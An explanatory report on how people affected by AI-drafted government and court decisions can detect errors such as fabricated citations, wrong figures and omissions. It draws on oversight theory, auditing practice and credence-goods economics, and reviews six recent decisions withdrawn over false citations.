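# Which errors in AI-drafted decisions affected people can and cannot detect

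## How AI-drafted decisions reach the people they affect

An AI-drafted decision is signed by a person or public body, but a language model wrote all or part of its text, or of the summary behind it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Given a case file and an instruction, a language model will produce a summary, a chronology or a finished letter in well under a minute. The prose is usually fluent, and false statements read as smoothly as true ones because the program produces both in the same way.

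The official who signs an AI-drafted decision is the first check on it. The second is the affected person, who can complain or appeal. An affected person is anyone whose rights, money or freedom the decision changes, with or without a lawyer. The value of this second check depends on which errors the person can notice, which depends partly on where in the process the errors arose.

### From the record to the appeal

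In an invented case, a woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The department assembles a record of the evidence, interviews, submissions and law on which it should base its decision. Her record contains a long medical file, a letter from her doctor, and the transcript of an interview in which she told a caseworker that she can walk to the shop on a good day, perhaps twice a month.

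A decision can go wrong before any AI is involved if the data about the person is inaccurate or incomplete. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop on how people can contest government decisions made with automated systems, lists such data as one of several sources of wrong decisions. For example, if a page is missing from a person's medical file, the language model will work from the remaining pages.

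Next the model condenses the record into a page or two for the caseworker (the UK Home Office has tested such a tool on asylum interviews). It may omit the doctor's letter, or keep the walk to the shop but drop "twice a month". Karl Hopkins, a British practitioner with a background in policing and safeguarding, sees much of the danger at this stage. Hopkins argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a summary can hide hesitation or turn real uncertainty into confident administrative language, so that the file misleads without containing a false fact. The next reviewer tends to start from the summary and not go back to the source. The mechanism is plausible, but Hopkins is writing from experience and gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

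The model uses the summary to write a draft with findings, reasons, a rule and an outcome. In doing so, it can introduce new errors, such as citing a precedent that does not exist, getting a sum wrong, misapplying a real regulation, or basing the whole refusal on one stray remark from the interview. It can also repeat errors already in the summary, and a draft that faithfully follows a bad summary will be wrong but internally consistent.

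The official reads the draft, perhaps edits it, and signs. If the summary and the draft contain the same error, the official can find it only by checking the record, because the two documents will agree. Hopkins suggests that people under time pressure check whether a polished draft reads right and forget to check whether it has dropped context or merged two accounts. When they do correct something, the file usually doesn't record the change.

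The woman receives a letter but normally sees neither the summary nor the first draft, and she cannot know that a model wrote either unless the department tells her. Landau and colleagues treat such notice as a precondition for contesting anything. If she appeals, whoever hears the appeal may well open the same file with the same summary on top, and she will be arguing against an account of her life that she cannot reconstruct.

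### How much official drafting AI does

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges they had identified, and 112 responded in December 2025. Of the respondents, just over 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used any of the listed tools.

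"Used AI in judicial work" covers many tasks, though. The most common was legal research, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5 percent. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 7.3 percent of judges used AI to summarise and 1.8 percent, or two of the 112 respondents, used it to draft the orders, opinions or judgments that they file.

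At the end of 2025, very few federal judges reported drafting decisions this way, but the true share of AI-drafted decisions is probably higher than 1.8 percent. A decision that rests on an AI summary counts as AI-drafted even if the judge typed every word of it. Clerks and other staff also write, and judges reported more AI use by the people in their chambers (39.8 percent for research and 16.7 percent for document review) than by themselves. A judge may not know about all of it. In 2025, two judges acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, PYMNTS reported. Rules also vary between chambers. Jaitley and colleagues found that 20.4 percent of judges formally prohibit AI use and 24.1 percent have no official policy.

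The survey's results could be skewed in either direction, because fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to do so. Only six judges from the courts of appeals took part. A report from the National Center for State Courts, a research and support body for American courts, covers judges chosen because they were early adopters, so it indicates how enthusiasts use AI but not how common the practice is. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, these judges found the biggest benefit in administrative work such as planning events and preparing speeches, though some also used AI to summarise long filings or draft written work.

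The figures for government offices are cruder. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, and nine times as many uses of generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*. But each "use" is a project, which might help with a handful of memos or with every refusal letter an agency sends, so the total doesn't show how many people received a decision that a model helped to write.

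Institutions that permit these tools tend to distinguish drafting from deciding. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, reports that the New York court system's advisory committee on AI has stated that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The distinction makes sense as a rule about responsibility, but it describes the benefit case less accurately. The caseworker there makes the decision, but bases it on a page whose contents a model selected, and selecting what matters from a forty-page file is a good part of judging it.

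Williams also points out that existing studies of legal AI give some figures on how often tools fail, but do not measure how likely someone is to catch a failure before it does harm. Deciding how far to rely on a tool requires knowing both, as well as how serious the failures are. Without such measurements, institutions depend on human review and, when that misses an error, on complaints from the people affected.

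### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists call relying on complaints "fire-alarm oversight". In the early 1980s, many scholars thought the US Congress had lost control of the agencies it had given so much power, because its members seldom inspected what the agencies did. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that these scholars were looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

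McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems without waiting for a complaint, as officers do when they patrol a neighbourhood. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits until affected people or other outsiders complain. Congress did little police-patrol oversight and a lot of fire-alarm oversight, and they thought this was a reasonable choice.

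Patrols take time and staff, and much of what they find may not matter to any voter. With alarms, legislators spend little time searching. As McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation?*, a later restatement of the argument, a complaint is evidence that the trouble matters to constituents, and the legislator who responds can claim credit for fixing it. McCubbins adds that alarms are likely to be better at making agencies comply with the law's goals. Congress has to make complaining possible, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 helps by requiring agencies to announce what they plan, take comments, and connect their decisions to the evidence before them. The remaining work falls to whoever has to watch the agency and raise the alarm.

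The argument that alarms suit Congress is mostly about what is good for legislators. McCubbins says openly that members of Congress suffer no political harm if some groups fail to take part even when their interests are at stake, because such groups seldom become an electoral force. A court or a benefits office aims, or ought to aim, to make the right decisions, including those about people who never write in, so the argument does not automatically apply to it.

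Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges to decisions that automated systems make or support, since a high rate of challenges may point to flaws in the system. This extends fire-alarm oversight, in which complaints prompt investigation, to automated decisions. The advice is sound as far as it goes, but treating a low rate of complaints as a good sign requires a further assumption.

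The assumption is that people who are harmed can tell. Hall and Miler (2008), who study why individual legislators intervene in agency decisions, summarise McCubbins and Schwartz as holding that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. This is plausible for the groups that Congress hears from. A trade association has lawyers, follows one agency year after year, and knows what a new rule will cost its members.

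The woman with the back injury has only one letter to go on. She knows she was refused the money, but she can't tell from the loss alone whether the refusal was a mistake, because a correct refusal would have hurt just as much. Some errors are obvious from the stated reason. The Regulatory Review recounts a case from Arkansas, which once used an algorithm to set disabled patients' level of home care. The algorithm, an ordinary assessment program with no language model, cut an amputee's hours on the ground that the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who knew the patient and saw that reason would easily recognize the error.

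### When an alarm is informative

A complaint may be mistaken or dishonest, and an overseer who acts on every one will be misled fairly often. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) used a simple game-theoretic model to study when an overseer can learn from an alarm such as a complaint.

An agency has proposed a new policy, *o*, to replace the existing one, *sq* (for status quo). Both are points on a line from 0 to 1. The two players are a legislature and a "fire alarm", a person or group with knowledge of the agency. Each has a favourite point on the line and wants whichever policy is closer to it. The alarm knows where *o* lies, but the legislature may not. The alarm tells the legislature that *o* is either better or worse for it than *sq*, and can lie. A third party, the verifier, then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and the alarm incurs a penalty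 *t* if the verifier exposes a lie. The legislature can also spend resources to find out for itself (the "police patrol"). It then accepts or rejects the proposal.

The expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. If the penalty is 0.4 and the chance of exposure is one in four, the expected penalty is 0.1, and an alarm whose expected gain from lying is smaller than that will report truthfully. The legislature can therefore rule out some possibilities even when it does not trust the alarm at all.

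Lupia and McCubbins derive four conditions that help the legislature learn:

- the alarm faces a penalty for lying;
- an informed party has taken some visible action that cost it something;
- the alarm and the legislature probably want the same outcome;
- someone may verify the message.

Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the alarm, and if a patrol is also too expensive, delegating power amounts to giving it away. The pair's *Learning from Oversight* (1994) also tries to derive the conditions for successful oversight that earlier scholars had assumed.

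The benefits office is in the position of the legislature, and the woman who appeals is in the position of the alarm. She wants the benefit whether or not the refusal was correct, so her preferences do little to make her believable. The time and effort she puts into the appeal make her somewhat more believable, but her credibility depends mostly on whether the office can verify her claim, and that depends heavily on the kind of error. If she writes that a precedent in the letter does not exist, a clerk can look it up in minutes. This is a source-checkable error, meaning a false statement in the text that anyone can expose by comparing it with one identifiable source. If she writes that the caseworker gave too little weight to her doctor, there is no single document to look up. Someone at the office has to go through the record and weigh it again, which is close to a patrol.

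Lupia and McCubbins define fire-alarm oversight as receiving signals from "informed parties". In their model, the informant always sends a message and always knows more than the legislature. They worry about informants who know the truth and hide it. They had little reason to worry about informants who do not know it, because the interest groups around Congress mostly do. But someone who reads a fluent, mistaken letter and finds nothing wrong with it will stay silent, and the office cannot distinguish this silence from that of a person whose letter was right. Stiffer penalties for lying and quicker verification would not help, since there is no message to verify.

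The woman would probably recognise the misreported walk to the shop, because she knows what she said. It is much less clear that she could discover that the summary left out her doctor's letter, or that the draft applied the wrong test to her injury. Whether an institution can leave its AI-drafted decisions to the fire alarm therefore depends on whether the people harmed by an error can tell that it has harmed them, which has to be assessed separately for each kind of error.

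## What it takes for an affected person to detect an error

For an affected person to get a mistake in a decision acknowledged, the document containing the mistake must first reach them. They must then read the relevant passage and recognise that something is wrong with it. Finally, they must complain, and whoever hears the complaint must agree.

An error counts as caught once it has passed all of these steps, meaning that someone noticed it, reported it and got the institution or a tribunal to accept that it was an error. The detection rate for a kind of error is the share of such errors that are caught. Officials and journalists also catch errors, but the steps described here are the ones an affected person takes.

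### The chain as a product

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the detection rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

detection rate = P(receives) × P(looks | receives) × P(recognises | looks) × P(complains | recognises) × P(succeeds | complains)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier steps. For example, P(recognises | looks) is the share of people who recognise the error among those who received the document and looked at the passage.

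Williams found no body of evidence on how detectable the errors of legal AI tools are, so the figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 90 percent of a certain kind of error reach the affected person in a document. Of the people who receive such a document, 30 percent look closely at the passage containing the error, and half of those recognise it. Of those who recognise it, 30 percent complain, and 60 percent of their complaints succeed.

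0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0243

About 24 of every 1,000 such errors are caught. None of the five factors looks implausible alone, but multiplying them produces a low detection rate. Teaching every reader to recognise the error perfectly would raise the recognition factor from 0.5 to 1, but the detection rate would still be just under 5 percent. The rate can never be higher than the smallest factor, so if any factor is zero, the rate is zero. For example, affected people cannot detect an error that exists only in a summary the department keeps to itself, however observant they are.

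The conditions in the formula matter because the people who look are not a random sample. Suppose half of all claimants have an adviser. These claimants look with probability 0.5 and, if they look, recognise the error with probability 0.9. For everyone else, both probabilities are 0.1. The averages across all claimants are 0.3 and 0.5, as in the illustration, and multiplying them gives 0.15. But the share of claimants who both look and recognise the error is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2, or 0.23. A researcher who gave the letter to a random sample of claimants and asked them to find the mistake would measure the 0.5 and, by using it in the formula, underestimate this share. The overall figure also hides a large gap between the groups, since 45 in 100 claimants with an adviser look and recognise the error, compared with 1 in 100 of the rest.

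An error can be detectable without being noticed, proved or corrected. It is detectable by someone who has, or could get, the material that would expose it. That person notices the error by comparing the decision with the material, and proves it by convincing someone who wasn't there. The institution corrects it by changing the decision.

The woman with the back injury would notice if her letter exaggerated the walk to the shop. Whether she could prove it depends on whether the department kept a recording or a full transcript. The department might accept that it misreported her and still refuse the benefit because it thinks the other evidence leads to the same answer. The error would then count as detected, although she would be no better off. A tribunal that hears the whole case afresh can also award the benefit without anyone having worked out what was wrong with the letter.

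### A letter with six errors

Suppose now that the same woman receives a fuller refusal letter, also invented. The allowance depends on her income as well as her health, and her doctor's letter comes from a consultant, the hospital specialist who treats her. The refusal contains six errors:

1. a citation to a tribunal ruling that does not exist;
2. a weekly income of £412, when her payslips show £142;
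3. no mention of the consultant's letter;
4. no consideration of the half award that the rules allow;
5. a conclusion in which a ten-minute telephone assessment outweighs three years of treatment records;
6. a correct quotation of the rule, which covers people who have difficulty on "most days", followed by reasoning that treats "most days" as "every day".

To expose the invented ruling, someone has to look up the citation in a database of the tribunal's rulings. The woman could do this on her phone, but she has little reason to doubt an official citation. An adviser who knows the leading cases would be suspicious sooner. If the tribunal publishes only some of its rulings, an empty search suggests that the ruling was invented but doesn't prove it. The department would then have to produce the ruling or admit that it can't.

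Checking the income figure takes only a payslip. The woman hardly needs one, since £412 is almost three times what she earns. An adviser who had seen only the letter would find £412 ordinary. Both this error and the invented ruling are source-checkable, but different people are likely to catch them.

The consultant's letter and the half award are omissions, meaning facts, authorities or options that the decision-maker should have considered but that do not appear in the text. To find the missing letter, someone has to compare the evidence mentioned in the refusal with the evidence the department received. The woman may well look for the letter if she posted it herself, but she may not know it exists if the hospital sent it straight to the department. Even if she notices that it is missing, this does not prove much, because officials do not mention every document they read. She would need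 the file, and preferably the summary that the caseworker used, to show at what stage the letter was left out.

To notice that the refusal omits the half award, the claimant would have to compare the outcomes it discusses with those in the regulations. Her payslips, medical letters and memory don't help, because none of them concerns half awards. A welfare adviser who handles such claims every week would notice the omission almost at once.

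The telephone assessment is an example of misweighting, which means giving evidence more or less influence on the outcome than it deserves. To detect this error, someone has to compare the influence the assessment had with the influence it should have had, and no document records either. The closest they can get is to read the whole medical file alongside the assessor's notes and judge how much an assessor can learn about a bad back from a ten-minute call. A doctor or an experienced tribunal member could do that, though two of them might disagree. The woman will probably feel that the department ignored her history, but a claimant whose history it had weighed properly might feel the same.

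An affected person can detect the misreading of "most days" without any outside material. They have to compare the quoted rule with the sentence that applies it, such as "You can manage stairs on some days, so you do not meet this condition." Someone used to reading rules will see that a person can manage stairs on some days and still have difficulty on most. Many other readers will see a quoted rule followed by a confident conclusion and assume that the official knows what the rule means.

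### Checking from the letter and checking towards it

Auditors have a useful way to separate some of these comparisons. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of public companies in the United States, classifies the claims managers make when they present accounts. One category, existence or occurrence, covers claims that the assets and liabilities are real and that the recorded transactions happened. Another, completeness, covers claims that the accounts include everything they should.

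The two claims require tests that run in opposite directions. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024), which sets out how to audit US federal agencies, gives an example of each. To test whether recorded expenses are genuine, the auditor picks expenses from the ledger and examines the invoices behind them. Starting with the invoices would miss a made-up expense, because it has no invoice. To test whether recorded revenue is complete, the auditor starts outside the ledger, perhaps with a log of shipments, and checks that the revenue from each shipment is recorded in the accounts.

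A claimant who checks her refusal letter line by line is running an existence test. This can expose the invented ruling and the income figure, but it will not lead her to the consultant's letter or the half award, because the refusal contains no line about either. To find those, she has to first list what should be in the refusal, then check it for each item.

For a completeness test, GAO tells auditors to select items from an independent population, a source likely to contain everything the accounts should include. An AI summary is a poor source for checking a refusal drafted from it, because the two will match even if both leave out the consultant's letter. A better source would be something that existed before the model processed the case, such as the post room's log of documents received, the recording of the interview, or the regulations.

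The auditors' scheme helps less with the other two errors, misweighed evidence and a misread rule. The telephone assessment and the treatment records both exist, and the refusal may mention both, so the first error lies in how they were weighed. This is a bit like the PCAOB's valuation category, which covers whether items appear in the accounts at appropriate amounts. But accountants have rules for valuing a building, and there is no rule for how much a ten-minute telephone assessment should count against three years of treatment notes. The misread rule doesn't fit any of the auditors' categories well.

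### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Economists have a different classification, based on when a buyer can judge what a seller has provided. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, once they have drunk it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Phillip Nelson introduced these two categories in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them.

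Car repair is the standard example. The mechanic knows better than the customer what the car needs. If the car runs again, the customer can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only a small adjustment (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

The wrong income figure is like a flaw in a shirt, because the woman can see it as soon as she opens the envelope. The half award may be more like the wine. She might learn of it months later, when a neighbour with a similar injury receives half the allowance, and by then the time limit for an appeal may have passed. How the telephone assessment was weighed is a credence good for her, and how "most days" was read probably is too. In one respect she is worse off than the driver, because when the fault comes back, the driver will at least find out that the mechanic did too little.

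Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic changed something, and a customer who knows enough to inspect it can also judge whether it needed changing. The same repair can therefore be a credence good for one customer but not another, depending on what the mechanic hands over and what the customer knows.

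Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that a patient with medical training may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and habits, so the gap does not reliably measure unnecessary surgery. But we would expect such a gap if experts take more care with patients who can check their work.

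Much of this literature concerns experts who cheat for profit. A benefits department need not gain anything from a mistaken refusal, so the analysis of incentives does not apply directly, but affected people have the same difficulty judging the work. Some of the remedies also apply. In many repair industries, trade bodies publish standard times for common jobs so that customers can check a bill. A department could similarly list in every refusal each level of award that the rules allow, with its reason for rejecting each. If it had not considered the half award, there would be a blank space that the woman could see without knowing the regulations.

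### Visible to whom

Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, which a reviewer can check against a source, from errors of omission, which leave no sign in the output. On this account, a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the tool's work, so reviewing the output is not enough even in principle.

That is broadly right for a lawyer checking a draft, the situation Williams has in mind, but less true for the person the draft is about. If the summary of the woman's interview mentions the walk to the shop but omits "twice a month", a lawyer would have to read the transcript to find the omission, while the woman can spot it in seconds because she was at the interview.

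Checking whether a draft is complete requires an independent list of what it should contain, and the affected person's memory serves as that list. Her memory is fallible, and she has an interest in remembering the parts that help her. But she can point the official to a particular answer in the transcript, and checking one answer is much quicker than checking all of them.

She can use her knowledge of the interview to do this only if the department shows her the summary. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the Home Office does not show asylum applicants such summaries. The misreading of "most days" does appear in her letter, but she may never notice it.

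The table gives a rough estimate of who could detect each of the six errors, and with what information. The "file" is the evidence the department held plus any AI summary of it. The adviser with the letter alone has not yet talked to the woman or seen her papers. The entries are judgments about a typical claimant and welfare adviser, not experimental results.

| Error | Claimant, letter alone | Claimant, letter and file | Adviser, letter alone | Adviser, letter and file |
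|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ruling | Could, but seldom would | Could, but seldom would | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong income | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missing consultant's letter | May suspect it, if she knows of the letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Half award not considered | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone assessment outweighs records | May suspect it | May suspect it, with more to point to | May suspect it | Can argue it |
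| "Most days" read as "every day" | Seldom | Seldom | Yes | Yes |

Seeing the file helps the claimant most with the consultant's letter and not at all with the half award. An adviser helps most with the half award and "most days", but would miss the wrong income without the file or the client's help. With both the file and an adviser, the claimant has a good chance of finding five of the six errors, and a respectable argument about the telephone assessment. Whether an error can be detected therefore depends on the error, who reads the decision, and what the department discloses.

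### What the law lets people see

A right to reasons gives the affected person something to check. If the letter contained only the word "refused", the woman would have no citation to look up and no rule to dispute, even if the caseworker had relied on a false citation and a misread rule.

In the United States this right is part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Landau and colleagues cite *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that the opportunity to be heard must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people being heard. They also cite a later ruling that required written notices in terms the claimant can understand. For automated decisions, they recommend giving people enough detail to understand how the agency reached its decision and what they must present to contest it.

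People with access to the file can find omissions, but the file may not include what the model produced. Falco (2025), a litigation lawyer, explains in *Decisions made by AI* that a Canadian tribunal usually has to produce the record that led to its decision. Falco suggests that this duty may now extend to the information officials fed into an AI tool, but concedes that the argument has so far failed in court.

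In *Haghshenas* (2023), an immigration officer refused an applicant a work permit, and the applicant asked how the officer had used Chinook, a program the applicant described as a form of AI. The court rejected the request. It held that any use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and because judicial review is about whether the decision was fair and reasonable. If courts applied the same reasoning to language-model summaries, claimants would not get the document they most need to find out what the officer never saw.

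Three British barristers take the opposite view in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group. They argue that fairness at common law entitles asylum applicants to know that officials are using AI on their claims, to know how, and to see the summaries. They think the case for disclosure is strongest for interview summaries, because applicants gave the information and are well placed to correct it. They also rely on the rights in UK data protection law to see one's personal data and have mistakes corrected, and they do not expect that law's exemption for immigration control to apply here. The opinion is a legal argument for one side, not a ruling, but it correctly identifies the interview summary as the document to ask for.

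Notice of AI use mainly affects whether people look for errors. A claimant who knows that a language model drafted her letter has a reason to look up its citation online and to ask for a summary she would not otherwise have known about. But notice alone gives her nothing to compare the letter with, and people might soon stop reading a standard line at the foot of every letter. Landau and colleagues want agencies to also notify the public before they adopt a system, so that advocates can challenge its faults before it affects many people.

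Disclosure also depends on record-keeping, because a right to see the summary is useless if the department has overwritten it. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track versions of their systems and keep thorough records, so that they can reproduce a decision when someone contests it. In the woman's case, the summary the caseworker read would be better evidence than a new one, because a language model may produce a different summary the second time.

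These rights do little to help people complain about an error once they have recognised it. A claimant who sees that £412 should be £142 may still not appeal. Landau and colleagues note that many people cannot afford a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity, and that appeals can involve confusing procedures, a lot of paperwork, and time away from work or from caring for someone.

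## Fabricated sources, false quotations and wrong figures

Anyone who doubts the invented ruling or the £412 income in the benefit refusal can settle the question with one lookup. Each is a specific claim about something outside the letter, so a person can check it without understanding the rest of the decision. The official who receives a complaint can repeat the lookup, so the complaint is more likely to succeed than most.

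Some lookups take more work than others. This list runs from the least effort to the most, counting the work of proving the error as well as noticing it:

1. A case that does not exist. Someone types the name or citation into a legal database and finds nothing, or finds a different case.
2. A false quotation. Someone opens the cited case and searches it for the words.
3. A misstated outcome. Someone reads the case, or at least its last page, and has to understand what the court ordered.
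4. A figure the person knows first-hand. She may notice it at once, but she has to find a document that proves it and get the office to accept it.
5. A figure produced by an undisclosed calculation. Someone has to work out how the office arrived at the number before looking for the documents that would refute it.

The order is based on judgment rather than measurement, and it assumes a reader who can use a legal database. A claimant without an adviser would probably notice a wrong figure about her own life long before she thought to look up a case.

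Between June 2025 and November 2026, judges in the United States, Canada, South Africa and Australia withdrew, overturned or halted six decisions that contained errors from the first half of this list. A language model definitely produced the error in some of these decisions, but this is only suspected in the others.

### Cases that do not exist

In October 2023, Nimat Shahid asked a court in the US state of Georgia to reopen her divorce. Her husband had served the papers by publication, a form of public notice for people whose whereabouts are unknown, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. The trial court refused, in an order that relied on two non-existent cases. According to the appeal ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the husband's lawyer appears to have prepared that order. The lawyer had already cited the same two cases in a response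 to Shahid's petition, so both the judge and Shahid's side could have looked them up before the judge signed the order.

Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases when she applied to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia let the appeal proceed in a one-page order, *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), dated 18 July 2024. The husband's lawyer then filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. On 30 June 2025 the appeals court vacated the trial court's order, ordered a new hearing there, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose.

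Shahid's appeal might have failed without the fictitious cases, because nobody had supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that Shahid had rebutted this presumption by showing that neither case in the order existed. If she had argued only that the judge was too generous in assessing the husband's efforts to find her, she would probably have lost because the transcript was missing.

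A false citation can also lead to a real case. In August 2026 Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at the South African body that arbitrates workplace disputes, allowed six former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Post Office was in business rescue, a legal process that shields a failing company from most lawsuits while managers try to save it. Fakude relied on a 2023 judgment that supposedly established that business rescue does not block such claims. Broughton (2026) reports in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination* that the citation belonged to a judgment about immigration and spousal visas. A reader could have caught the error by reading the judgment's first paragraph, but not by checking only that the citation led to a real case.

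The managers running the rescue found that the case did not exist and went to the Labour Court. Acting Judge Sean Snyman stopped the arbitration on 15 October, the day it was due to begin, and called Fakude's ruling a "nullity". The full review of the ruling is still to come. The workers had no reason to look for the error because it favoured them. They must now wait until the Post Office leaves business rescue to pursue their claims. In a dispute between two parties, whichever side an error hurts has a motive to check for it. But if a benefits office wrongly awards money based on an invented ruling, nobody outside the office is likely to complain.

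In Tasmania, the affected person first had to obtain the document containing the error. Susan Neill-Fraser served 13 years in prison for murdering her partner and has always said she is innocent. In December 2024, two years after her release, the state's parole board barred her from saying so to the media. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation, challenged the condition in April 2025, and the board replaced it with a broader one the next month, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser*.

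The board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary. The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the document cited cases to support Sue Neill-Fraser's parole conditions, and that her lawyers told the court those cases did not exist. She could not have found this out from the wording of the conditions. According to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*, her legal challenge revealed the document's contents.

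Neill-Fraser's lawyers raised the false cases with the court in August 2026, according to the SmarterArticles (2026) blog post *Fake Case Law, Real Gag*. The board withdrew the condition on 25 August. On 15 September, Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the conditions invalid because the board had not followed a fair procedure, the conditions were legally unreasonable, and their meaning was uncertain. None of these grounds depends entirely on the false cases, so Neill-Fraser might have won without them. But she had been in court for 16 months when her lawyers raised them, and the board acted within weeks. During those months, she could have been sent back to prison for seven years, the rest of her sentence, if she had broken the conditions, according to Guardian reporting cited in the blog post.

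### Quotations, outcomes and the court's own file

Someone has to open the source to detect a false quotation or a misstated outcome. A misstated outcome is one of the simplest kinds of misgrounded citation (a citation to a real source that does not support the attached statement).

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a suit by shareholders who accused CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading them. On 22 July, Andrew Lichtman, a partner at the large law firm representing CorMedix, sent the judge a letter listing errors in the opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes them. In three of the cases that Neals cited in support of letting the suit continue, the courts had dismissed the claims. The opinion also attributed quotations to judgments that do not contain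 them, and two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making.

One of the false quotations was "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive." A court might well have written that, and a lawyer skimming the opinion could agree and read on. Searching the cited judgment for the sentence takes a few seconds, but the reader needs a reason to search. The company Lichtman represented had just lost the motion, which was a good reason to read closely, but it did not ask the judge to reconsider.

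Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter. By then, lawyers suing a different drug company had cited it in support of their own claims. They agreed to withdraw the citation after the opposing law firm noticed some of the opinion's errors. The replacement opinion, which came in late August, reached the same result as the first, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

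A false quotation is much harder to check if the decision does not say where it comes from. In 2024 a division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board stripped a man of the refugee status he had held since 2016, because of a Hungarian conviction for harassing his former partner. He said he had not known about the conviction and the police had invented the charges. The law excludes people who committed a "serious" non-political crime before they arrived, so the case depended partly on whether harassment was serious enough. The board's decision quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be a serious non-political crime.

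Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the decision attributed a quotation to the Federal Court without naming a case, so there was no specific judgment to check. To refute the quotation, someone had to search all the court's rulings. Judge Angus Grant reported on 3 November 2026 that it appeared in none of them, and sent the case back to the board. He would have forgiven a forgotten citation to a real ruling, or an accurate paraphrase with no citation, but the invented sentence answered the very question the board had to decide.

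Some errors concern the court's own file. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in southern Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the law as prohibiting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the law, and referred to declarations, a form of written testimony, by four people with no involvement in the case.

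Exposing the four declarations required comparing the order with the list of documents filed in the case, since a database of case law would not have revealed the error. The lawyers on either side hardly needed to look, because they knew whose testimony they had filed. A teacher or parent reading about the order would have had no reason to doubt the names. The defendants asked for a correction, the plaintiffs did not oppose it, and the court replaced the order on 23 July.

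### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table orders the six decisions by how long their errors stood. Each period runs from the decision to its withdrawal, replacement or reversal, except in the South African case, where it ends on the day the judge stopped the arbitration.

| Decision | False statement | Who raised it | Time it stood | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi school order | Parties and declarations not in the case; misquoted law | State's side | 3 days | Confirmed |
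| CorMedix opinion | False quotations; three misstated outcomes | Company's lawyer | 23 days | Confirmed |
| South African labour ruling | Non-existent judgment | Managers of the Post Office's rescue | About 2 months | Inferred by the judge |
| Georgia divorce order | Two non-existent cases | The wife, on appeal | At least 11 months | Suspected |
| Tasmanian parole conditions | Non-existent cases in the supporting document | Her lawyers | About 20 months | Probable |
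| Canadian refugee decision | Quotation from no known case | Federal Court, on the man's challenge | At least 22 months | Not established; his lawyer doubts it |

How long an error stood had little to do with how hard it was to check. Two non-existent cases, which rank among the easiest errors to check, stood in Georgia for most of a year even though Shahid had already pointed them out. The misstated outcomes in the CorMedix opinion take more reading to detect, but they stood for about three weeks.

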